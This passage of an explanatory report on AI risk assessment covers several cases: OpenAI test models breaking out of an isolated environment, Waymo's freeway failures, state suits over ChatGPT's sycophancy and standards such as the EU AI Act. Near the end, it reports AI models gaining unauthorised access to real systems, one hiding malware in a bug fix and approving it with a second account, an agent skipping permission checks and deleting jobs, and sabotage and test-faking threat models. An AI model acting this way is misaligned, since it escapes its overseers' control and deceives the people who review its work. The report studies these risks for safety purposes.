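OpenAI assumed that the environment was isolated. After 5 July it also seems to have assumed that repairing the known flaws would restore the isolation. Its account of those two days lists repairs but does not mention any attempt to break out again before the tests restarted. In an August letter to OpenAI, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) alleged that the company "failed to confirm" that the environment was secure, and the dates that OpenAI later published support this allegation. OpenAI says the controls balanced security against usefulness, given how it understood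 the threat at the time.

The design of the test also gave the models a reason to look for other routes. The test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has solved, and ExploitGym's creators had said that some might be impossible. Those 198 tasks are 22% of the test but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's network. Anyone writing a threat model for the test would have needed to consider what a persistent model does when it has no legitimate way to finish a task.

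An assessment of ChatGPT would not have answered that question. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. The test was a separate use case, with different permissions and fewer safeguards. Critics of mass-casualty scenarios want assessors to start from actual uses. Those uses include a laboratory's tests for catastrophic capabilities.

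### Waymo's cars and closed freeway lanes

Alphabet's Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. In FOX 11's *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways*, a spokesperson said the company did not limit which Los Angeles freeway routes its cars could take.

At the launch, Pierre Kreitmann, an engineering director at Waymo, told reporters that collisions are more severe at freeway speeds and that construction and police activity can be different there, according to Baron, in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. He made these remarks at a press event, not in a published risk assessment, but a year later California gave construction and police activity as the two reasons for its order.

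The first failures were 13 entries by Waymo cars into freeway construction zones. Waymo described them to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Six happened in Phoenix on two days in April, when cars drove past signs closing a ramp. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars dealt with closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. It started installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

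On 5 November three driverless Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway, as Kelety reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every city where it offered them.

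The department's order is an official finding about a hazard. Waymo says the construction-zone entries caused no injuries or collisions, and nobody has contradicted that. Waymo called the entries "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), while the department called them recurring. Waymo's own recall report supports the department's description, because the report and the November closure together bring the total to 16 entries on four separate days.

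Waymo had foreseen the risk and noticed the failures, but it was wrong about how well its repairs worked. The April measures did not prevent the May entries, and the June software did not prevent those in November. The 19 weeks without entries from 25 June to 5 November could easily have been mistaken for proof that the software worked. From the launch to 18 May, cars entered closures on three days in about six months. Days are a better measure than cars here because cars running the same software tend to fail together. If the June update had changed nothing and such days came at random at the same rate, there would still have been about a one-in-nine chance of no entries in those 19 weeks.

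The June software also improved how the cars respond to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone. The improvement might therefore not apply when police hold back traffic on an open freeway, although the published documents don't show whether that explains the incident of 6 November.

Federal investigators are also examining whether a late 2025 software update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update. California now requires evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations before it will consider letting them back on freeways, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks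 Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

### ChatGPT and vulnerable users

OpenAI intends ChatGPT for people aged 13 and over and requires those under 18 to have a parent's permission. Since January 2026 it has estimated users' ages and applied extra safeguards to those it judges to be minors, according to AFP's *Florida sues OpenAI, CEO Altman over ChatGPT 'endangering kids, deceiving parents'* (2026).

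OpenAI had written about emotional reliance long before the lawsuits. In its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, it warned that people might form social relationships with the AI and noted that some early testers had used language suggesting a bond with it. In May 2025, after withdrawing an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not specifically tested the update for flattery before release. It also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier.

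In a December 2025 letter, 42 state attorneys general had also warned OpenAI and other AI companies about chatbots that flatter users and encourage emotional dependence. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reported that the letter cited at least six deaths in which chatbots had allegedly played a part.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits. They allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable people at risk, according to Taylor, Friedman and Matelis's *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (2026). According to the complaints, the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. Arizona calls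 ChatGPT "uniquely sycophantic" and claims this design encourages compulsive use among minors, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*.

OpenAI's spokesman Eric Porterfield replied that the company had built "industry-leading, age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect (McLaughlin, *States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice*, 2026). OpenAI also says that 90% of its teenage users use ChatGPT only for learning, building skills or productivity, and that half of those who use it for conversation take a break when reminded.

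These percentages leave a large group unaccounted for. A Pew survey in 2025 found that 59% of American teenagers used ChatGPT. If OpenAI's 90% holds for them, about 5,900 of every 100,000 teenagers use it for something else. The figures also don't show what happens to the half who keep talking after a reminder.

The evidence in the suits is uneven. Florida cites researchers who posed as a teenager and reportedly received harmful advice about eating and self-harm. This is direct evidence about ChatGPT, but it comes from a few staged conversations. Florida also cites a study of teenagers who used Character.AI, a competitor's product. Under consumer protection law, the main question is whether OpenAI misled people, which is narrower than whether ChatGPT harms them. The states could therefore win without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death, or lose even if some users had come to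 harm.

If the states are right, OpenAI wrongly assumed that its age rules and safeguards would keep vulnerable users safe. The Florida Attorney General's Office also alleges, in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, that the company suppressed internal safety warnings. If that is true, someone had identified the risk, and the failure lay in how managers responded.

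The suits also combine concerns from both sides of the dispute between everyday and catastrophic risks. The plaintiffs complain mostly about conversations with young users, but some also cite the Hugging Face break-in. One of their demands would stop OpenAI from developing self-improving AI unless the company can ensure that the AI is aligned with human values, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026).

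### The register entries that could have helped

The companies' internal registers are not public, and some may have contained the right entries. For each case, the table compares a plausible but weak entry with one that would have exposed the assumption.

| Case | Weak entry | Better entry |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test | Control: the models run in isolation | Residual risk: if the isolation fails, a model without its cyber safeguards is on the internet. Review trigger: any unauthorised connection stops all runs until testers have tried and failed to break out |
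| Waymo's cars | Control: new software recognises construction zones | Control: new software has passed a stated number of closures of different layouts. Review trigger: one more entry anywhere |
| ChatGPT | Event: a minor sees unsuitable content | Event: a person in distress, or a child who has given a false age, comes to depend on the chatbot over months. Review trigger: a rise in the share of young users who talk to it daily about personal problems |

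A review trigger needs a fixed response as well as an alert. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, but staff let the run continue. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. It improved that monitoring by studying this incident, so the estimate may not hold for a different incident.

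By the rule of three, Waymo's cars would need to encounter about 3,000 closures in a row without entering any for the company to be 95% confident that they enter fewer than one in 1,000. The result would apply only to similar layouts.

The ChatGPT row is the hardest to write because emotional reliance builds up gradually. The pharmacy's check for customers in crisis looks for signs of distress in one conversation, but a person who becomes more isolated over six months might never write a message that triggers it. To detect this, the company would have to track each person's use over time, which means collecting more data about them.

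### Hindsight bias

The better entries were easy to write because we know the outcomes. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once we know it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975. He gave people a description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, told different groups different endings, and asked how likely each ending had been. People who were told an ending rated it as more likely than people who were told none did, even when it was false.

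OpenAI writes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to a faster response. That is a reasonable defence for an ambiguous alert. If its monitoring raised 300 alerts a year like the one on 27 June, and one of them preceded a break-in, stopping tests for a day after each alert would lose 300 days of testing to prevent one break-in, and staff might sensibly refuse. OpenAI has not published the real numbers. The defence is much weaker for 5 July, when responders confirmed that agents had taken administrator control of a service inside the test environment, which showed that the isolation had failed even without knowledge of Hugging Face.

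Waymo was in a similar position in November. Its engineers might not have guessed at launch how a car would respond to a particular row of cones, but by the summer the company had seen one repair fail.

These cases can show how a risk assessment goes wrong, but not how often, because they came to attention only because something failed. OpenAI may have run thousands of tests without an escape, and when a risk register prevents an accident, there is no accident to study. Three cases are also a small sample, as incident databases now record hundreds each year.

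Waymo claims that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which could be true even if they were very dangerous near construction. Suppose that closures make up 0.1% of the miles they drive, that they crash there 20 times as often as humans, and that they crash 82% less often everywhere else. If humans crash at the same rate in both places, the overall reduction would still be 80%. The average would therefore hide the danger to construction workers, and crash rates in closures alone would give a misleading picture of the taxis' overall safety.

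Assessors can reduce hindsight bias by withholding the outcome from reviewers. They could give reviewers OpenAI's record up to 7 July, mixed with records of tests that ended without trouble, and ask which tests they would have stopped. If the reviewers chose to stop the harmless tests just as often, the warnings were probably clear only afterwards. Companies would have to share the records of their harmless tests.

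## What standards and laws require, and what organisations do

Standards and laws partly determine whether a company keeps records of its harmless tests, or has a risk register at all. The main international standards are voluntary, and the European Union's risk management duties for high-risk AI don't start until December 2027. US federal agencies already have to publish a yearly list of their AI uses, so there is more public evidence about these agencies than about most companies.

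### Voluntary standards

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 for organisations of any kind. It divides the work into four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (describe the system's context and possible impacts), measure (test and monitor) and manage (choose a response to each risk and carry it out). Each function lists outcomes that an organisation should be able to demonstrate, and NIST has matched these outcomes to the clauses of the standard ISO/IEC 42001.

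The pharmacy's team has already achieved some of these outcomes. It has written down the agent's intended use (Map 1.1) and the residual risks to customers (Manage 1.4). Other outcomes would take more work. To achieve Map 5.1, the team would record the likelihood and size of each impact, including benefits, but its register lists only harms. To achieve Manage 2.1, it would consider whether something other than AI could do the job, such as a searchable page of approved leaflets.

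Under NIST's Measure 1.1, an organisation starts with its most significant risks and documents any that it can't measure. This is relevant to the dispute over whether to focus on everyday uses or catastrophes, since a team that followed it could not leave out a harm just because it had no data. However, NIST doesn't specify how much weight an unmeasured risk should get.

ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI as a whole. It is also voluntary, but organisations can be certified, as *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems under the AI Act and Beyond* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) explains. The organisation must define how it will assess AI risks (clause 6.1.2), carry out the assessments at planned intervals and after significant changes (8.2), and put the chosen treatments into practice (8.3). It must also separately assess the system's impact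 on individuals, groups and society (8.4). An employer that follows the standard would therefore have to consider the effects on applicants, even if its only objective is to fill posts cheaply.

A certificate applies to the management system, not to individual products. An employer could therefore hold a certificate while its CV tool marked people down for career breaks, as long as the employer had followed its own process.

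ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance on applying ISO 31000 to AI. According to Ziosi and colleagues, it lists sources of risk such as a lack of transparency or a complex environment. It also recommends considering how controls might fail and looking for possible events in usability studies, interviews and incident reports on similar systems.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used for hiring, credit and critical infrastructure. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, from deployers, who use it. The CV-screening tool would be high-risk, so Article 9 would require its provider to set up, document and maintain a risk management system for as long as the tool is in use. The European Commission's *Article 9*, an official copy of the text, sets out four steps.

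1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks from intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate other risks that come to light through monitoring after the system is on the market.
4. Adopt measures to deal with the risks.

Providers must remove or reduce risks through design where technically feasible, add controls for the risks that remain, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The residual risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, must be "judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who makes this judgement or by what standard.

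The wording on misuse is untidy. The fourth step refers back only to the first, which covers intended use, so a provider might argue that it must assess foreseeable misuse but need not act on it. However, a later paragraph requires providers to reduce the risks identified and evaluated under all the steps, so the better reading seems to be that they must act on misuse too.

Article 9 prescribes no way of scoring risks, so a provider could use a risk matrix with all the faults that Cox described. But it does require providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have set in advance. The CV tool's provider might set a threshold of fewer than 1% of cases in which hidden instructions change the score. By the rule of three, it would need 300 test CVs without a failure to be 95% confident of meeting it.

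The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by supplying technical information. It therefore probably leaves out the accumulated harm that results when many employers' tools share a model and reject the same applicants, because no single provider could prevent that harm through design.

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and firms that use AI to assess credit or to price life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Article 27* lists what the assessment must cover:

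- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the people likely to be affected
- the specific risks to those people
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The deployer then reports the results to the national market surveillance authority. A city council would have to do this before screening CVs with AI, but a private firm using the same tool for the same kind of job would not.

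The European Commission's AI Office has to write a template questionnaire for fundamental rights impact assessments. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by the civil-society group ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, sets out a five-phase method for public authorities.

Neither article applies yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone both, as shown in the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, sixteen months later than planned, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the difficulties partly to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

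A system already on the market by those dates is exempt until its design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that started selling a CV tool to private employers in November 2027 could therefore keep that version outside Article 9 indefinitely. How long the exemption lasts in practice will depend largely on whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change.

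An online pharmacy in the EU would probably not have to follow either article for a customer-service agent that answers questions and issues small refunds, because that work isn't on the list of high-risk uses. The pharmacy would have to tell customers that they were talking to an AI, which might stop some of them from mistaking its answers for a pharmacist's. But this law would not require the pharmacy to assess the risk of a wrong dose.

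Canada goes further in prescribing a method. Since 2019, federal departments have had to complete an online questionnaire before they automate a decision about people. Irigoyen and colleagues count 51 questions about risk and 34 about safeguards. The answers determine the project's level, from I to IV, and a Level IV project needs outside peer review. A fixed questionnaire makes projects easier to compare, but people filling it in may not look for risks it omits.

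| Instrument | Status | Who has to act | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Voluntary | Any organisation that adopts it | Outcomes to achieve |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with optional certification | Any organisation that adopts it | The organisation defines its own |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Voluntary guidance | Any organisation that adopts it | Suggested techniques |
| AI Act, Article 9 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers of high-risk systems | Required steps but no scoring method |
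| AI Act, Article 27 | Binding from December 2027 | Public bodies and some private deployers | Six topics and a template |
| Canada's directive | Binding since 2019 | Federal departments | A fixed questionnaire with a score |

### The US federal inventory

US federal agencies publish their AI uses at least once a year under the AI in Government Act of 2020 and a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), according to the Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory*. Each entry gives an agency's answers to a questionnaire about one use, including its purpose, its stage of development, whether it is "high-impact" and how the agency manages the risks. An inventory lists uses rather than risks, so it isn't a risk register, but an organisation needs to know about a use before it can assess it.

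The most thorough study of these records, *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026), compares three years of them.

| Year | Entries | Fields in each entry |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 710 | 10 |
| 2024 | 2,133 | 62 |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 36 |

These figures put growth in 2025 at 69%. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives 105%, because it uses a lower 2024 total of 1,757.

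Some of the growth comes from better reporting. According to FedScoop, NASA listed 425 uses in 2025, a rise of roughly 2,260%, which implies about 18 the year before. NASA alone would then account for more than a quarter of the increase across the government. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told FedScoop that the increase probably reflected both new uses and better reporting, and also NASA. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, compared the same eleven agencies across two years in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). Their total rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, much less than the threefold rise in the whole inventory.

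US federal agencies classed 445 of their 2025 AI uses as high-impact. Government Executive (2026) reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs had 215 of them, including software that summarises clinical data and a voice assistant for its call centres. OMB requires agencies to report on the testing, impact assessment, monitoring and appeals process for each high-impact use. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) finds that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of this information.

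That figure may make the gaps seem larger than they are, because an entry counts if it lacks even one answer. If each entry needed ten answers, and agencies gave each answer 82% of the time independently of the others, about 86% of entries would still lack at least one. Das and colleagues also find that agencies left fewer required answers blank as the inventory grew. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet the minimum risk management requirements, so the 2025 inventory partly shows work in progress.

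MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reported before the deadline that the FBI had not completed the required impact assessment for any of its nine high-impact uses. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, said that the remaining requirements were under way and that its inventory was incomplete. Das and colleagues also find that agencies reported established operator training for fewer than one in five high-impact uses. Agencies often list a person who can correct the system as a safeguard, but an untrained person is less likely to notice its errors.

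### Uses that dropped out of the rules

In 2024, agencies had to report extra information about uses that affected people's rights or safety, including those that "significantly influence" an outcome. For 2025, OMB narrowed this to uses that form "the principal basis" for an outcome. Das and colleagues matched 272 uses that fell under the 2024 rule to entries in the next inventory. Of these, 44 (about one in six) were no longer in the category that required extra reporting, so their agencies no longer had to report impact assessments, monitoring or appeals for them. Most gave no reason for the change or used a template sentence.

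Brookings matched the records separately and found 32 such downgrades among 207 uses, a similar share. Nine were Justice Department systems for law enforcement, and the downgraded uses included software that sorts threats for FBI field offices. The risk from this software did not fall when OMB changed the definition. If the software ranks a real threat last, an agent may reach it too late, even if the agent's judgement is arguably the principal basis for deciding what to do about each threat.

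Ziosi and colleagues warn that organisations may game such categories to avoid regulation. The downgrades don't prove that agencies did this, because honest officials applying a narrower definition would also have moved some uses out of the category. Without written reasons, outsiders can't tell which happened.

Outsiders also struggle to follow a use from one year to the next. The 2024 file has no identifiers, 704 of the 2025 entries have none, and agencies rename their systems. Das and colleagues had to match entries by title and description, and could link only 150 uses across all three years. For four questions that agencies had to answer about the same uses in both 2024 and 2025, one agency supplied 89% of the answers that newly appeared and another accounted for 84% of those that disappeared. How complete an entry was therefore depended more on the agency than on the AI system.

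Das and colleagues compare the result to a palimpsest, a manuscript scraped clean and written over. They recommend permanent identifiers, saved versions and a reason for every reclassification. Ziosi and colleagues similarly advise that risk registers document how the organisation identified each risk, what it assumed, and what has changed since. The pharmacy can do this easily by never deleting a score. If the superintendent pharmacist lowers the rating for wrong dosage advice, the old rating stays in the register with the date and the reason.

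A comparison across 72 countries, cited by Das and colleagues, found that public registers of AI systems rarely include questions about risks, appeals or outside evaluation.

### What is known about other organisations

There is much less official evidence about organisations outside the US government. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), examines how people assess high-risk AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. It draws on 38 interviews in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*. In its press release, FRA (2025) reports that providers generally knew about risks to privacy, data protection and non-discrimination, but that many did not consider the wider effects on fundamental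 rights. For example, such a provider might test a benefits tool for bias but not consider how a claimant could challenge its decision.

The 38 interviews help show what people overlook, but they can't show what share of organisations assess their uses of AI or keep a register. The fieldwork also took place in 2024, around the time the EU adopted the AI Act (van der Have, 2025, *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence*), and organisations have had two years to improve since then. Even an accurate count of completed forms would overstate how much assessment takes place, because some data scientists fill in the templates after the work is done, as Nahar and colleagues observed.

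### Banks and models that do many jobs

Some industries had rules of this kind long before the current AI standards. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) analyses 684 US federal documents about AI and finds that they cover finance and healthcare comparatively little, although experts rate both sectors as relatively vulnerable. The analysis leaves out many general rules that don't mention AI, including an important set for banking.

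In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another US banking regulator issued guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from decisions based on faulty or misused models. They described a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates. Banks were to keep an inventory of their models, have people independent of the developers validate each one, and compare its output with what later happened. The comparison works well for a model that predicts loan defaults. If it predicts that 3% of a group of borrowers will default and 6% do, the bank knows something is wrong.

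*The do-it-all machine* (Xiao, 2026) reports that banks are hurrying to understand the risks of multi-purpose bots. Language models fit poorly into the 2011 approach. Their output is usually text, so they may not count as models under its description, although a tool that uses one to score complaints by urgency probably would. A contract summary has no later outcome to check it against, and it can be accurate in every sentence but omit the clause that matters most. The supplier may also replace the model between validations.

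If a bank uses one language model to summarise contracts, draft letters and sort complaints, a single inventory row for the model would hide the differences between these uses. With a row for each use, the bank can name a different owner, test and review trigger for each. It also needs to record which rows share a model, because a fault in that model would affect all of those uses.

### Where frontier practice departs from the standards

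Risk management is less developed at companies that build general-purpose models. Ziosi and colleagues reviewed each stage of risk management for such models in April 2026 and sorted the open problems into three types: those where experts disagree, where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and where people agree on what to do but don't do it. They put unintended uses in the last group.

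According to one review of published work, an organisation has to look beyond the intended use when it sets the scope of an assessment. Article 9 of the EU AI Act also covers foreseeable misuse. The review concludes that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically, but it gives no percentage, so this is a judgement rather than a measurement. The judgement is plausible because developers are inconsistent in their use of model cards and system cards, the documents that describe a model's uses and limits, and methods for anticipating misuse are still immature.

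The work is also much harder for a model's developer than for the pharmacy, whose team could learn about most unplanned uses from its telephone staff. SaferAI's method produced 560 combinations of attacker, target and method for cyberattacks alone. Ziosi and colleagues suggest that developers' security teams, security experts from other sectors and independent researchers should work on the problem. They leave out deployers, who are often the first to hear how customers use a system.

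Responsibility for a general-purpose model is hard to divide, because one company may build it, another adapt it and a third sell the result. Ziosi and colleagues find no standard way to list the parts a system depends on or who is responsible where those parts connect. The amended AI Act addresses part of this by requiring a high-risk system's provider and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the supplier will give. If someone turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must also cooperate, unless it has clearly stated that nobody should change the system in that way. That exception could encourage companies to rule out high-risk uses on paper without preparing for them.

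Developers' safety frameworks focus on what a model can do and how it tends to behave. They cover its tools, access and operating setting less systematically, though the setting made a great difference in OpenAI's escaped test.

Developers also differ from safety regulators in how they decide what risk is acceptable. Regulators often set limits on the harm itself. In British nuclear power, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Frontier developers mostly set thresholds for capability instead, and add safeguards when a model crosses one. These thresholds let a company act while experts still disagree, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that safeguards are harder to justify and calibrate when they aren't tied to a particular accident or harm. Capability thresholds also work poorly for harms that a model's test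 scores don't reveal, such as damage to fundamental rights.

Many developers also measure marginal risk, the extra risk a model adds compared with some baseline. The baseline might be human performance, the company's previous model or a competitor's model, and companies disagree on which to use. Suppose every developer may release a model if it adds no more than 5% to the risk from the riskiest model already available. Ten releases in a row could each meet this condition while the risk rose by 63%. A fixed baseline would reveal the increase. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses one, the tools available in 2021.

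## Frontier developers' risk reports and their outside reviews

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published long accounts of how it rates its own catastrophic risks, so that outsiders can follow its work from threat model to rating and look for mistakes. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) was a trial of the format. It concluded that the risk of a model acting on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe was very low, but not negligible.

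Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has required risk reports since February 2026. Anthropic must publish one every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that could add significant risk. In the same revision, Anthropic withdrew a commitment to keep its models' risks at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It argued that if careful developers paused and others didn't, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic could therefore carry on without meeting its industry-wide recommendations, as long as it judged that the benefits justified the risks.

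### Four threat models and their ratings

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February covers four threat models. For each, Anthropic describes how the harm could happen, what its most capable models can do and tend to do, and which controls are in place, then gives a rating. Anthropic considers both the risk its models add to the risk from other developers' models and the total risk if every developer had similar models and practices. It published a second *Risk Report* (2026) in August.

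| Threat model | What could happen | February | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, later called misalignment in high-stakes settings | A model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with its systems or decisions and makes a later catastrophe more likely | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | AI speeds up research so much that it upsets the balance of power or escapes human control | Very low | Low |
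| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Individuals or small groups with few resources obtain one | Very low but not negligible | Higher than in February, but not above low |
| New types of chemical or biological weapon | Better-resourced teams create something far more destructive than COVID-19 | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The August report covers both kinds of weapon in one chapter, so readers disagree about whether it has three threat models or four. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, counts four, which matches the number of ratings. It also states that automated research "stays" at low and that only two ratings rose. But Anthropic had rated automated research very low in February, so three of the four ratings rose between February and August.

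### The argument about misalignment

Sabotage would do its harm indirectly. A model that helps to write an AI company's code might, for example, hide a flaw that a later and more dangerous model could exploit. In February, Anthropic gave priority to versions of this threat that could raise the chance of a global catastrophe by half or more. If that chance were 2%, for example, sabotage would raise it to 3%. Anthropic lists eight pathways:

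- deliberately poor work on safety research in general
- sabotage of particular safety projects
- hidden weaknesses in code
- poisoned training data for later models
- escape to outside computers
- a lasting unauthorised deployment inside the company
- sabotage at other AI developers
- tampering with decisions in major governments.

Its February case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to take any of them had four parts. Experience with earlier models and with the training process gave little reason to expect dangerous goals. Tests before release found no sign of such goals. The model was not capable enough to have faked those results. It also had limited ability to reason without writing its steps down, or to complete very long tasks unaided. The case depends heavily on these limits, because the test results count as evidence only if the model could not have faked them.

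In August Anthropic reorganized the argument around eight claims and a formula. The new version divides misalignment into three kinds. For each kind, the formula multiplies the probability that it exists, the harm it would do and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Misalignment is pervasive if it appears across many situations, so that tests should reveal it, and context-dependent if it appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss.

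| Kind of misalignment | Risk before safeguards | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |

Anthropic's argument also depends on its claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that its list of pathways is sufficient, and that the risk of someone deliberately engineering a misaligned model is low.

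The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the claims one by one in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He accepts the formula as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its terms. He also disagrees that safeguards would be somewhat likely to contain pervasive misalignment, because any such misalignment would already have escaped detection. Suppose there is a 2% chance that it exists, and safeguards normally prevent 70% of the harm. The expected harm is then 0.6% of what the misalignment would cause without safeguards. If safeguards would prevent only 10% of the harm from a model that had already passed every test, the figure is 1.8%, three times as much.

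Most of the other claims depend on the one about covert capabilities, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of them would fail without it. The evidence for it is that models did badly on tests of reasoning silently, leaving incriminating thoughts out of their written reasoning and disguising their actions. A model that was good at hiding its abilities might also do badly on such tests. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its argument, along with the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes.

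The August report also includes Claude's review of Anthropic's assessment. According to Mowshowitz, Claude raised the concern that training may have made the tests less informative. Publishing the objection was useful, but a review by Anthropic's own model can't count as independent.

Mowshowitz objects most to the claim that the list of pathways is sufficient. The eight pathways were the same in February and August, and he doubts that ruling out eight chosen threats also rules out unexpected ones. The February threat model covered innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but according to Mowshowitz the August version excludes honest mistakes and careless code.

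An incident that Anthropic disclosed in the same report shows how hard that distinction is to apply. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led it to start further agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Whether the incident belongs in the threat model depends on what that agent intended. Anthropic believes it meant to delete only its own jobs but can't confirm this, because its monitoring did not cover the employee or the agents.

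### Why the rating rose

In April 2026 Anthropic assessed a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and rated the misalignment risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". By August the rating had risen to low, mainly because of events during cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two sets of incidents. On 30 July the company reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were running without their cyber safeguards, and a mistake in the setup of another firm's test environment had let them reach the internet. On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in a test where it had deliberately been given internet access. According to rud.is, the institute ran one challenge 122 times with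 several models, and in ten runs a model acted against real targets. In the most serious case, a model tried to add malicious software to an open-source project by hiding it in a genuine bug fix, and used a second account to approve its own change.

Anthropic still thought that its arguments probably supported a rating of "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain. This is reasonable, because a company that has just learned that its test environments leak should trust its other assumptions a little less, even if no numbered claim has failed. But it also means that the rating came from a judgement about the argument as a whole, which readers can't reproduce from the claims. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic could hardly have kept the old rating anyway, because it rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, and the total risk can't be lower than the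 risk from one source. Because the ratings are words rather than numbers, nobody outside the company can tell whether the estimated risk doubled or rose tenfold.

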